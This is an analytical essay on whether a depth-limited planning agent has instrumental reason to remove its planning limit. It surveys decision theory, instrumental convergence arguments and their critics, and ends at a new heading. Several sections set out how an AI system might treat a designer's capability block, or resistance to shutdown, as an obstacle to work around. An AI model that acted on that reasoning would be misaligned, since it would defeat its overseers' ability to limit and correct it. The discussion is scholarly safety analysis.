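# Whether an agent with limited planning ability has reason to remove the limit

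## Planning limits and the reasons an agent could have to change them

Planning, in artificial intelligence and decision theory, means choosing an action by working out the consequences of each available action. Any planner that runs on a real machine has to stop tracing those consequences at some point. Suppose a planner looks two steps ahead, and one of its available actions is to change itself so that it looks four steps ahead. Does it have reason to take that action?

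An agent with limited planning ability seems to have reason to remove the limit, since planning further ahead would help with whatever goal it has. Some writers on AI have extended this claim to nearly all goal-directed agents, and others dispute it. The question is difficult partly because "has reason to" is ambiguous. It can mean that removing the limit would in fact help, or that the agent's own calculations would show that it helps. These can differ, because an agent that plans only two steps ahead may struggle to work out what the third and fourth steps are worth.

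### Expected utility and bounded agents

The usual yardstick for a choice is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with the probability of each outcome as its weight:

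EU(act) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances. If utility equals money, the bet's expected utility is ½(−10) + ½(20) = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to zero. When a course of action brings rewards over many steps, its utility is usually the sum of those rewards, sometimes with the later ones discounted.

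An agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility is a maximiser. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian describe perfect rationality, the classical notion of rationality in economics and philosophy, which requires an agent to maximise expected utility at every instant. A perfectly rational agent can still be wrong about the world, because the probabilities it uses come from its own beliefs. Such an agent cannot exist outside trivial settings, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. By Russell and Subramanian's figure, a chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

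Real agents are bounded agents because finite computation, search depth, memory or knowledge limits their decisions. Herbert Simon drew attention to the idea in 1955, when he called for an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. Below, a bound is a limit on one capability, usually planning.

Russell and Subramanian argued for holding such agents to a different standard, bounded optimality, an idea that had been current in AI since about the mid-1980s. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. This standard is for designers, who compare programs from outside, whereas the two-step planner has to judge the alternative using the program it is already running.

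### Planning depth, objective horizon and the edge estimate

Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent's planner searches before it acts. The objective horizon is how far into the future outcomes count towards the agent's goal. A chess program may search eight moves deep while its goal is to win the game, however many moves that takes. Changing its planning depth affects how well it pursues that goal, whereas changing its objective horizon changes the goal itself.

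*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation horizon from the planning horizon. The problem fixes the evaluation horizon, which is part of the measure of success and which the planner cannot change. The planning horizon is a setting of the planning algorithm and can differ from the evaluation horizon. Both can take the form of a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A discount factor is commonly converted to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 corresponds to ten steps and 0.99 to a hundred. In their experiments, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues scored every plan at 0.99, whatever lower factor the planner had used to produce it. It is common to plan with a shorter horizon than the problem specifies. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss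 Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) describes planners that do this to save computation, at the risk of worse plans.

The term "planning horizon" has at least two meanings in the field. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) uses it for the discount factor in the objective that an agent learns to maximise. An artificial-intelligence textbook, in section *1.5 Agent Design Space*, uses it for how far ahead an agent looks when it decides, and calls an agent "myopic" if it looks one step ahead. In this report, a myopic agent is one whose objective counts only near-term outcomes, however far ahead its planner searches.

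Behaviour alone often cannot show whether an agent is unable to plan far ahead or does not care about distant outcomes. The textbook's example is a dog that comes when its owner calls, to get a treat, but plausibly does nothing for the sake of a goal some months away. The dog would behave the same way in either case, but better planning would get it more of what it wants only if the cause is its inability to plan that far.

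A planner that stops at a given depth still has to put some number on the situations it has reached. That number is the edge estimate, and it stands in for everything beyond. With depth d, the score of a course of action is

score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_d + V(s_d)

where each r is the reward at one step, s_d is the situation after d steps and V is the edge estimate. Engineers use this form in model predictive control, a method for steering robots and other machines in which the controller plans a short stretch, carries out the first action and then plans again. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025), for instance, adds up the costs over T steps and lets a neural network supply the value of the last state.

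The accuracy of V, the value estimate at the planning horizon, matters as much as the search depth. Hatch and Boots (2021) write in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* that too short a prediction horizon leads to myopic decisions, but an accurate value estimate at the horizon in effect lets the controller reason over an infinite horizon. With a perfect estimate, a one-step planner would choose as well as one that searched to the end.

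*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) tested a plain breadth-first search on Atari games. The search picked the branch with the most reward inside its tree, which amounts to estimating that no reward lies beyond the tree's edge. With up to 100,000 simulation steps, it looked about a third of a second ahead. In many games, that was enough to collect immediate rewards and stay alive, but little else.

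Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied a more informative estimate of value at the edge of a search that still takes little compute: the average result of playing at random from that point on. They analyzed 155 deterministic game environments, 10 to 200 steps long. In about two thirds of them, an agent played optimally by choosing the immediate action with the best average result under random play. They define a task's effective horizon as, roughly, the number of steps an agent must search before random play at the edge is good enough to identify the best action. In most of these games, the effective horizon was far shorter than the game. It is unclear how far this result extends beyond a benchmark of deterministic games, but it is evidence against the assumption that a shallow planner must be choosing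 badly.

### Where a bound can sit

A planner may look only two steps ahead for several different reasons. Its objective may give no weight to outcomes after the second step. Its search procedure may include an instruction to stop expanding possibilities at a set depth. The hardware or runtime may end the search early because of limits on memory, processor speed or time. Training feedback that rewards only near-term results can produce an agent that acts on near-term results. Finally, the agent's model of the world may omit or wrongly predict whatever comes after a certain point.

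Existing systems illustrate most of these. Lefebvre and Durand say that where data are scarce, practitioners tend to treat real-world problems as ones in which only the immediate reward counts. Doing so puts the bound in the objective. The Atari search's simulation budget is a runtime bound, because the same procedure would have continued further with a larger budget.

*HaM-World* (2026), which compares several systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, gives a good example of a planning limit set in the search procedure. Its own planner looks six steps ahead, and a rival, TD-MPC2, looked five steps ahead in the same tests (three in its official configuration). In both systems, an operator can change the depth after training, for example from two steps to four, by editing one number and leaving the learned weights as they are.

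A third system in the comparison, DreamerV3, has no such number to edit. It acts through a learned policy, without searching, and uses imagined sequences of eight steps (fifteen in the official version) only during training. Any short-sightedness it has must therefore come from its training or its objective. An agent of this type would need to acquire a planner before it could increase its planning depth.

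The limit's location among these places affects what the agent could gain by removing it. The example below limits the search procedure but not what the objective counts.

### The two jobs

An agent has one task and three options at the start. It can take a small job, which pays 3 at once and ends the task. It can take a large job, which pays nothing for three steps and 10 in the fourth. Or it can buy an upgrade, which takes one step, costs 1, and raises its planning depth from 2 to 4. Both jobs remain open after the upgrade. There is no discounting or chance, so expected utility is total payments minus costs.

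| Course of action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small job | 3 | | | | | 3 |
| Large job at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | | 10 |
| Upgrade, then large job | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The agent's objective counts the payments in every column, but its planner has depth 2 and an edge estimate of zero, so it scores each job by adding only the first two payments. The small job scores 3 and the large job scores 0. If these are its only options, the agent takes the small job and forgoes 7.

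Planning one step deeper would change nothing, since the third step of the large job also pays zero. At depth 4, the plan would include the payment of 10, and the large job would rank first. A better edge estimate would also reverse the ranking, with no added depth. The correct value for the position two steps into the large job is 10, but any estimate above 3 would lead the planner to choose that job. In this task, a default estimate of zero amounts to assuming that nothing worth having lies beyond the second step, so it is less cautious than it may look.

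Two agents with the same planner can give up the same amount for the same upgrade, yet whether each one benefits depends on what it would have done otherwise. An agent that would have taken the small job gets 9 with the upgrade instead of 3, a gain of 6. An agent that would have taken the large job anyway, because it had a good edge estimate, gets 9 instead of 10, a loss of 1.

### Three claims about the upgrade

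People who say that such an agent has reason to remove its bound may be claiming any of the following, and often run them together:

- The change would serve the agent's goal.
- The agent's own decision procedure would register that the change serves its goal.
- The agent would act on it.

The table shows whether the change would serve the goal, at least for the agent that would otherwise take the small job, but not how that agent scores the upgrade. This is somewhat like a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws in the study of bounded rationality, between the normative standard for judging a decision, the advice suited to a decision-maker with particular abilities, and a description of what the decision-maker actually does. The true values correspond to the standard, and the agent's conduct to the description. The advice category fits less well, because good advice for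 a two-step planner might come from someone who can see all five steps.

An agent's choice about whether to upgrade its planner may not match its estimate of the upgrade's value. A maximiser may give the upgrade a positive score and still pass it over because another option scores higher. A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, may settle for the small job if an expected utility of 3 is enough. An agent that sometimes acts at random could choose the upgrade without having scored it well, and another might accept it out of a habit left by past training. So an agent's decision to extend its planner would not by itself prove that its calculations favoured the extension, nor would a refusal prove that the extension was worthless.

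A recent proof shows that an agent with limited planning ability can fail to recognize an action that would serve its goal far better than the one it chooses. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) considers software that chooses scientific experiments by how much information each choice would yield within d steps, relative to its cost. Some actions, such as building a microscope, yield no information themselves but make later experiments possible. Suppose that the software can always run a weak test that slightly favors the right answer, and that a decisive test becomes available only after a chain of d + 1 constructions. Within d steps, starting the chain produces the same observations as spending the same amount on an action that does nothing, so the two get the same score. The weak test scores higher because it yields some information, so the software keeps choosing it,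 even when completing the constructions would have led to an answer at far lower cost.

A planner with d + 2 steps of search would solve that case. But for any fixed depth there is a chain one link too long, and the shortfall against the best plan has no upper limit. Hassoon and Dredze built these cases to expose the failure and do not claim that they are common in real science. Their result also does not apply to planners with a suitable edge estimate, meaning a separate value for capabilities that are useful beyond the search depth.

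This theorem doesn't settle whether the upgrade is worth taking, because the deeper planner resembles the microscope closely but not completely. A microscope gives the same planner new actions, whereas the upgrade changes the planner that will choose between two jobs that were both open from the start. To evaluate the upgrade, the depth-2 planner needs a value for what happens after the step that costs 1, and that value depends on a choice the depth-4 planner will make. The payments in the table don't determine whether the depth-2 planner can predict that choice, or has grounds to trust it without predicting it.

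## The case that goal-directed agents will want more cognition

The best-known argument for removing the limit is that better thinking helps with almost any goal, so an agent with some understanding of itself has reason to improve its own thinking. The argument leaves aside how a shallow planner would work out the value of that improvement. Its main proponents are Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

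### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes a rational agent much as economists do, as a maximiser of expected utility. He says that to predict its behaviour, one should look for the actions that would most increase its expected utility.

A goal-directed agent probably has good reason to improve its own software or hardware, because a better algorithm helps with every later decision, while most actions help only once. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) concludes that AI systems will be highly motivated to discover and make such changes. But the effects of a bad change also last. If a modification slightly altered the agent's goal, all of its later work would go towards something else. The agent therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) predicts that almost every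 such system will build a careful model of itself and spell out its goals, so that later versions keep to them.

One example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. An article on the website of Self-Aware Systems argues that if this robot could reach its own source code, it would want to improve its algorithms, and so would have reason to study computer science and compiler design. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) comes close to discussing planning depth, because it mentions that the robot would like to improve its chess search algorithms. The robot's programmers did not give it these aims, which follow from its goal of winning and the fact that better search wins more games.

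Omohundro's 2007 talk gives a rule for how much improvement the robot should seek, called the resource balance principle. An agent should divide its resources among its parts so that a little more given to any one part would add the same expected utility. He compares this to designing a body with limited room for a heart and lungs. If a larger heart would help more than the lung tissue it displaces, the heart should grow until that is no longer true. By this rule, a planner should search deeper only while extra computation helps more there than it would elsewhere, for example in improving the edge estimate. An agent with a tight planning bound and plenty of idle processing power would have reason to loosen the bound, but no reason to seek unlimited depth.

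Everything so far assumes an agent that already maximises expected utility, which no bounded agent does perfectly. Omohundro argues that agents who fall short of this can waste resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive round in circles, wasting fuel and time. Natural selection removes such flaws only when they reduce the number of offspring animals have, but a self-improving system can look for them before they cause any loss. Omohundro expects this process to push AI systems of any initial design towards expected-utility maximisation.

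The agent that takes the small job is flawed because its search stops too early, not because its preferences are circular. It would have to use that same search to examine itself. In a later talk at Monash University, whose abstract is on the Self-Aware Systems site, Omohundro modelled a fully rational mind that designs or adapts a computationally limited one. He reported that the limited mind often has the same drives as the rational one. But the fully rational mind does the designing in this model, so the result doesn't show that a limited mind could recognize which changes to itself are worth making.

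Omohundro considers it "a hopeless task" to keep goal-directed systems from improving themselves. He argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that if changing itself really would serve a system's goals, the system will treat being locked out of its own code as a problem to solve, like any other obstacle to those goals. He adds that giving the system an aversion to changing itself would still leave it other means of improvement.

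This reply assumes that the change would serve the system's goals, and Omohundro elsewhere describes designs for which it would not. In the Self-Aware Systems article on the chess robot, he proposes building early AI systems with values that confine them to particular hardware and a fixed amount of energy, or that require human approval for changes to themselves. An agent that values staying within a limit has a reason, by its own standards, not to remove it. Omohundro warns that such systems would be less capable than freer ones, and that the added values are easy to word badly. For example, a robot with a revulsion to being near cash machines might rob the customers from slightly further away.

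### Bostrom's definition and its exceptions

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but writes of "instrumental values" instead of "drives", because "drive" suggests an inner urge. He notes that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to file them. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make agents with many different final goals more likely to achieve those goals, in many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

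Bostrom argues that improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He therefore expects cognitive enhancement to become an instrumental goal for many types of intelligent agent. He makes a similar case for information. He notes that free information never has negative value in standard formal models, but that these models rest on idealizations that often fail in practice.

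Most of Bostrom's discussion of enhancement concerns exceptions. One is that intelligence may not be worth the time and effort it takes to acquire, or the storage and processing power it uses afterwards. He cites the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. In the example of the two jobs, an agent that would otherwise take the small job, worth 3, benefits from the upgrade if the resources it requires are worth less than 7. If they are worth more, the agent does better to stay as it is.

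An agent with access to reliable expert advice may also be indifferent to having more intelligence of its own, according to Bostrom. Suppose the two-step planner could ask a four-step planner, free of charge, which job to take. It would take the large job at once and receive 10, which is 1 more than it would get by upgrading first. This exception covers many practical cases, because an agent that can consult an outside planner has less to gain from improving its own planning.

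An agent might also have reason to keep a limit because it values being ignorant of certain facts, or because others will trust its commitments only if it stays limited. Some improvements are useless to a particular agent. A bookmaker can exploit an agent with inconsistent probabilities by offering it a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but an agent that never bets has little reason to spend effort removing every inconsistency.

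Even an agent with a modest goal may have reason to want more cognition. Bostrom considers a maximiser whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent never has reason to stop if checking has no relevant downside and nothing else has higher expected utility. More thinking would be of some use to it for the same reason, as long as that thinking made a mistake less likely.

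Bostrom's strongest claim is that a rational agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so gain a decisive advantage. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* quotes a nearly identical passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For agents in ordinary positions, he claims only that they would tend to value cognitive enhancement.

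He also says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons, which is why he writes mainly about superintelligent agents. This makes the thesis harder to apply to bounded planners, because the agents that would gain the most from an upgrade may be the least likely to recognize it.

### Yudkowsky on bounds that an agent has reason to defeat

Yudkowsky developed the argument on Arbital, an online reference work that he helped to create. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* sets a stricter test than Bostrom's. A strategy counts as convergent if the best policies an agent could find would include it for at least 90 per cent of a broad class of goals, a threshold the entry describes as arbitrary. A strategy that is only better than doing nothing can fail this test, just as a traveller to San Francisco has no reason to buy a $20,000 plane ticket when another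 seller charges $400.

More planning depth could easily fail this test, since a better edge estimate or a good adviser might achieve the same result with fewer resources. A broader strategy is more likely to pass. The entry lists "improving cognitive processes" among the strategies that people have argued are convergent, and that includes both better edge estimates and deeper search. So agents could generally have reason to improve their cognition even if they often have no reason to deepen their search.

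The entry adds that the incentive won't affect a program's behaviour unless the program represents itself as achieving more of its goals when it has more computing power. Training could produce similar behaviour without that understanding. If programmers add computing power and the system then performs better, training may reinforce whatever behaviour accompanied the addition. The agent doesn't need a separate desire for computing power in either case, just as people who buy plane tickets to get somewhere don't need to be fond of tickets.

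Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* applies this argument to limits on an agent's capabilities. Large gains in capability between training and use are among the main reasons to expect trouble in aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) with human aims, so designers would probably want the first AGIs not to improve themselves as fast as they can. But if the incentive to self-improve is strong and convergent, an AGI would by default look for ways around a simple block. The entry concludes that any proposal to limit an AGI's capabilities creates a strong need for a way to remove the incentive itself.

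Yudkowsky objects to relying on a block alone because the system would want to defeat it, and the block would work only as long as the system failed to find a way past it. The entry invokes his nonadversarial principle, that designers should never build a system that tries to do something harmful and then try to stop it. It also invokes his Omni Test, which a system passes if it would still be safe after suddenly becoming all-knowing and all-powerful. A system held back only by its inability to remove a bound fails that test. If the block is in the software, the system's code also contains a part that the system itself would not approve of.

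Ruling out more plans may not help. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an agent whose preferred plan is ruled out may choose the most similar plan that its designers failed to rule out. The hope in Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures* is therefore to find a general method of keeping unwanted incentives from arising. The pressure to self-improve as fast as possible is first on its list of incentives to remove. The entry suggests generalizing utility indifference, a proposal for adjusting an agent's utility so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown. It treats this as an unsolved problem.

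Finding a way around a planning limit takes planning, so a shallow planner may miss any route with more steps than it can plan. Similarly, the software studied by Hassoon and Dredze keeps running weak tests because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to account for the benefits of building a microscope. Yudkowsky's argument allows for this, but he would consider it poor protection because it lasts only until the agent becomes more capable by some other means.

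### From more resources to more planning depth

Most of these arguments are informal, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) stated one version mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model universe has separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in each region, and its available actions there depend on the resources it assigns to that region. A resource is anything an agent can possess that can make more actions available, including energy, matter and technology. Actions may consume resources or produce new ones.

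The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final states of the regions. A strategy is a complete sequence of actions and resource assignments, and the agent simply takes the best one:

chosen strategy = argmax U(strategy), over all feasible strategies

where argmax means "the option that gives the highest value of". The theorems ask when this agent will gather resources from a region whose state it does not care about. They use the idea of a "cheap lunch", a course of action in that region that may need some resources to get started but never uses any up, and that yields new ones.

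The first theorem shows that if an optimal strategy leaves enough resources idle to run a cheap lunch, at least one optimal strategy gathers resources from the region. For the second theorem, let u be the highest utility the agent can reach without anything from the region. If resources from a cheap lunch there would make possible a strategy worth more than u, every optimal strategy gathers resources there. The third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, but whose utility for the region's possible states varies by no more than Δu. Every optimal strategy still gathers resources there if the cheap lunch would make possible a strategy worth more than u + Δu.

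Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose it wants 1s in region A, which holds two 0s, and cares nothing about region B, which holds two 1s. If it leaves B alone, the best it can do is burn one bit in A and use the energy to flip the other, for a utility of 1. If it burns both bits in B, it can flip both bits in A, for a utility of 2. Every optimal strategy therefore burns everything in B. If the agent also valued each 1 in B at w, leaving B alone would be worth 1 + 2w, so the agent would still burn both bits in B whenever w was less than ½.

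The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's claim obvious. But the theorems show how much the conclusion depends on the agent's ability to find the best strategy. The agent in the model compares all feasible strategies over its entire history, so it has no planning limit to remove and nothing to gain from more planning. Given the two jobs, it would take the large job at once and never buy the upgrade.

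Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is not suited to predicting when a bounded agent would begin to pursue instrumental goals. They suggest that a model of bounded agents might reveal further convergent incentives, such as acquiring computing power and becoming more rational. They also acknowledge that their agent is outside its environment, so the model can represent changes to the agent only crudely, for example by letting it act effectively only once in a hundred turns until it obtains a certain resource.

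A model of why agents seek more resources would need three changes to address whether they would also seek more planning depth. The planner would have to be part of the environment, so that an action could change its depth. The agent would have to choose by a limited search, with an edge estimate of the value of situations where the search stops, instead of picking the best of all possible strategies. That estimate would have to assign a value to the situation in which a deeper planner takes over.

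Extending the model to cover a new planner would also require a new argument that the change does no harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can say that resources are never detrimental, because an agent can leave a resource unused. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a new planner, which would choose what the agent does next. Computing power is an intermediate case. More of it could let an agent search further if the agent's limit came from a shortage of computation, but not if its search procedure was written to stop at two steps.

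Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) reached a related result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by asking which actions are best for most possible goals. Suppose going left leads to one final state and going right leads to a choice of three. If only the final state matters, and the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the best state is on the right three times out of four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Their main example of losing options is shutdown.

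These results also do not extend to planning depth. The upgrade in the example of the two jobs opens no new options, and the results assume an optimal policy, which is the one that unlimited planning would find. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later showed that the tendency extends to many non-optimal decision procedures, provided that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices widely enough. This removes the assumption of perfect planning, but someone would still have to show that a deeper search gives the agent more outcomes to choose from, in the sense their theorems require.

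### The argument in numbered steps

Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about cognition in general, and none of them set out the argument for planning bounds step by step. Put together and applied to a planning bound, their claims give the following argument:

1. The agent chooses actions for their expected contribution to its goal.
2. More planning depth would lead to better decisions, and the improvement would be worth more than it costs and more than the agent could get by other means, such as advice.
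3. The successor, meaning the agent as it would be after the change, would pursue the same goal.
4. The goal places no value on keeping the bound.
5. The agent's own calculations reflect premises 2 to 4, and rank removing the bound above its other options.
6. Premises 2 to 5 hold for a wide range of goals and situations, at least among sufficiently intelligent agents.
7. Therefore, such agents generally have an instrumental incentive to remove a bound on their planning.
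8. An agent with that incentive treats whatever protects the bound as an obstacle to its goal.
9. Therefore, designers who leave the incentive in place should expect the agent to look for ways around the bound, and a dependable bound requires them to remove the incentive.

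## The case that the argument does not show a general incentive

Several philosophers accept that better cognition often helps an agent reach its goals, but deny that this shows what goal-directed agents in general will do. Most are arguing against the prediction that AI systems will seek power over people, and discuss cognitive enhancement only as one item on a longer list. Much of what they say also applies to a limit on planning ability.

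### Worth having and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow argues that Bostrom's account of convergent instrumental values conflates the claim that more intelligence or resources would be useful to an agent with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might well fail. He thinks that people who say an AI system "will be incentivised" to improve itself often defend the first claim and then rely on the second.

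Some people have told him that such improvements would cost a superintelligent agent much less. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the objection assumes something about what the agent wants. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time it spends improving itself delays the milk. This example works only if the agent can already plan the trip. An agent that couldn't find a route to the shop might deliver the milk sooner by improving its planner first.

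Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction under the names Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and puts more weight on an agent's other values. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

The same can be true of an agent with a planning bound. In the example of the two jobs, an agent that would otherwise take the small job gains 6 from the upgrade. Suppose buying the upgrade means disobeying an operator, which the agent counts as a loss of 8. More planning depth would still earn the agent more money, but it does better by its own standards if it keeps the bound.

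Thorstad also asks how far an agent would go in pursuit of power. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and very few want control over all of humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek control on that scale. The corresponding question for planning is how much depth an agent has reason to want, and what it has reason to give up for it. In the example of the two jobs, depth beyond 4 would add nothing.

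One objection is that an AI system may lack the moral scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing banks. He grants that trained systems can develop unintended goals, as when an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys instead. But he thinks such drastic errors are less likely in systems that have learned about human morality from vast amounts of text. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It declined and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model that states the right values in conversation may not act on them in a long task where breaking a limit would help.

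### An agent with random desires

Gallow takes a different approach and assumes that nobody knows what the agent values. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so Gallow treats the agent's desires as a random draw. He starts with all the ways the world might turn out, which he calls worlds, and gives each world W a number D(W) for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. The draw meets three conditions:

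- The expected value of D(W) is the same for every world.
- Values above that average are as likely as values equally far below it.
- Learning the value of one world reveals nothing about the value of another.

Gallow's agent is a maximiser that can care about which act it performs as well as about the results. He asks whether the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing certain acts from a menu of n. This is a low standard for convergence, because an act could meet it and still be unlikely.

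Between any two acts, the odds are even. Whatever the acts are, random desires are as likely to favour the first as the second. With three or more acts, some can still have a better chance of coming out on top. If the desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has this standard deviation:

σ × √(sum of the squared probabilities of its possible outcomes)

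An act that is certain to produce one world has a spread of σ. An act with four equally likely outcomes has a spread of σ/2, because good and bad outcomes tend to average out. The act with the wider spread is more often the best or the worst available, so the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their chances of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that in a one-off choice among three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50 per cent chance.

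Gallow doubts that this bias towards leaving less to chance favours cognitive enhancement. An agent doesn't know what it will choose once it can think better, so enhancement seems to leave more to chance. The bias would then count slightly against it.

That step is less certain than the theorem. The theorem treats the probabilities of an act's outcomes as fixed, whatever the agent's desires are. But an enhanced agent would choose based on its desires, so those probabilities would depend on what it wants. Similarly, someone who asks a stronger chess player to finish a game can expect a better result without being able to predict the moves.

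Gallow's second bias, towards preserving desires, shows how an open choice can be an advantage. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, and can first change its desires to ones that favour a. If it changes them, it will certainly end up with a. If it keeps them, it will get whichever it now likes better. Keeping them is better whenever the agent prefers the better of the two worlds it could then reach to the one it would reach by changing them. This happens two times in three if the values of all three worlds come independently from the same continuous distribution. An observer can't tell whether an agent that keeps its desires will end up with a or b, but having that choice makes keeping them more attractive.

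The third bias is towards having more choices later. Gallow imagines an agent that is offered one prize a day. It can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, it takes the first only if it prefers that prize to all nine others, so it waits nine times out of ten. The bias appears both in agents that fix a plan at the start and stick to it and in agents that predict their own later choices and reason backwards from them.

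Gallow describes a game in which the safe option ends the agent's choices, while an agent that plays a round of Russian roulette and survives faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option, because more of its possible plans begin with playing. A bias towards having later choices is therefore not a bias towards staying alive.

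### Whether a deeper planner has more choices

When Gallow posted a draft of the paper online, one reader objected that none of his models included an action like those on Bostrom's list. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers and lasting a million steps. At each step, the agent could either make a small edit to the numbers or improve its technology, which would let it make larger edits from then on. The reader expected that the agent would improve its technology first for the vast majority of random goals.

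Gallow answered that he aimed to prove things about every decision, not about one model. In this world too, random desires are as likely to favour any one complete plan as any other. He didn't know whether the agent would improve its technology, because more plans might begin that way but those plans might also leave more to chance. The reader replied that the question is whether the best plan begins with the improvement, and that comparing two particular plans doesn't answer it.

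Even when any two plans are equally likely to be preferred, one first step can be much more likely than the others. In the prize game, nine of the ten equally likely plans begin by waiting, so the agent will probably wait first.

An agent can also have reason to improve itself without gaining any extra choices. Suppose an agent on a number line has eleven steps to get as close as it can to a target. The target is equally likely to be at any whole-number distance from 1 to 100, to the left or right. At each step the agent can move one place left or right, or stay put. It can instead spend the first step fitting a motor that makes each later move cover ten places. The motor gets it closer to the target for 85 of the 100 possible distances, although the agent has three options at each later step with or without the motor.

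Gallow's third condition excludes goals like this one. An agent that wants to be at 60 also prefers 61 to 90, so the value of one position is a good guide to the value of its neighbours. Other readers of the draft objected to the condition for this reason, and most ordinary goals do seem to violate it. His theorems therefore don't rule out that agents with ordinary goals often have reason to improve themselves. The number line example doesn't establish that they do, because its result depends on how far away the targets are. If all of them were within eleven places, the motor would never help.

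Like Hassoon and Dredze's microscope, the motor gives the agent new actions and leaves its planner unchanged. Gallow's agent is ideally rational, so it has no planning bound to remove. Applying his method to the two jobs anyway gives four complete plans: either job immediately, or either job after the upgrade. If the agent's desires about the four plans are random, it buys the upgrade half the time, because half the plans begin with it. But it would choose a pointless one-step delay that kept both jobs open just as often. Removing a bound can therefore count as "more choices later" in Gallow's sense, but only because it adds a decision point, and the extra planning depth does not affect the result.

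Thorstad makes a similar objection to Turner and colleagues' theorems on keeping options open, whose main example is shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, but this would mean that the number of states reachable from an option is a poor guide to what agents will do, including in the shutdown case.

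Counting the plans that a bounded agent can find would be more relevant. The depth-2 planner misses the large job no matter how much the job pays, while the depth-4 planner finds it, so removing the bound widens the range of goals the agent can pursue effectively. The reader of the draft acknowledged that representing intelligence in the proposed world would require a model of a bounded agent, and Gallow's framework doesn't include one.

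### What it means to promote a goal

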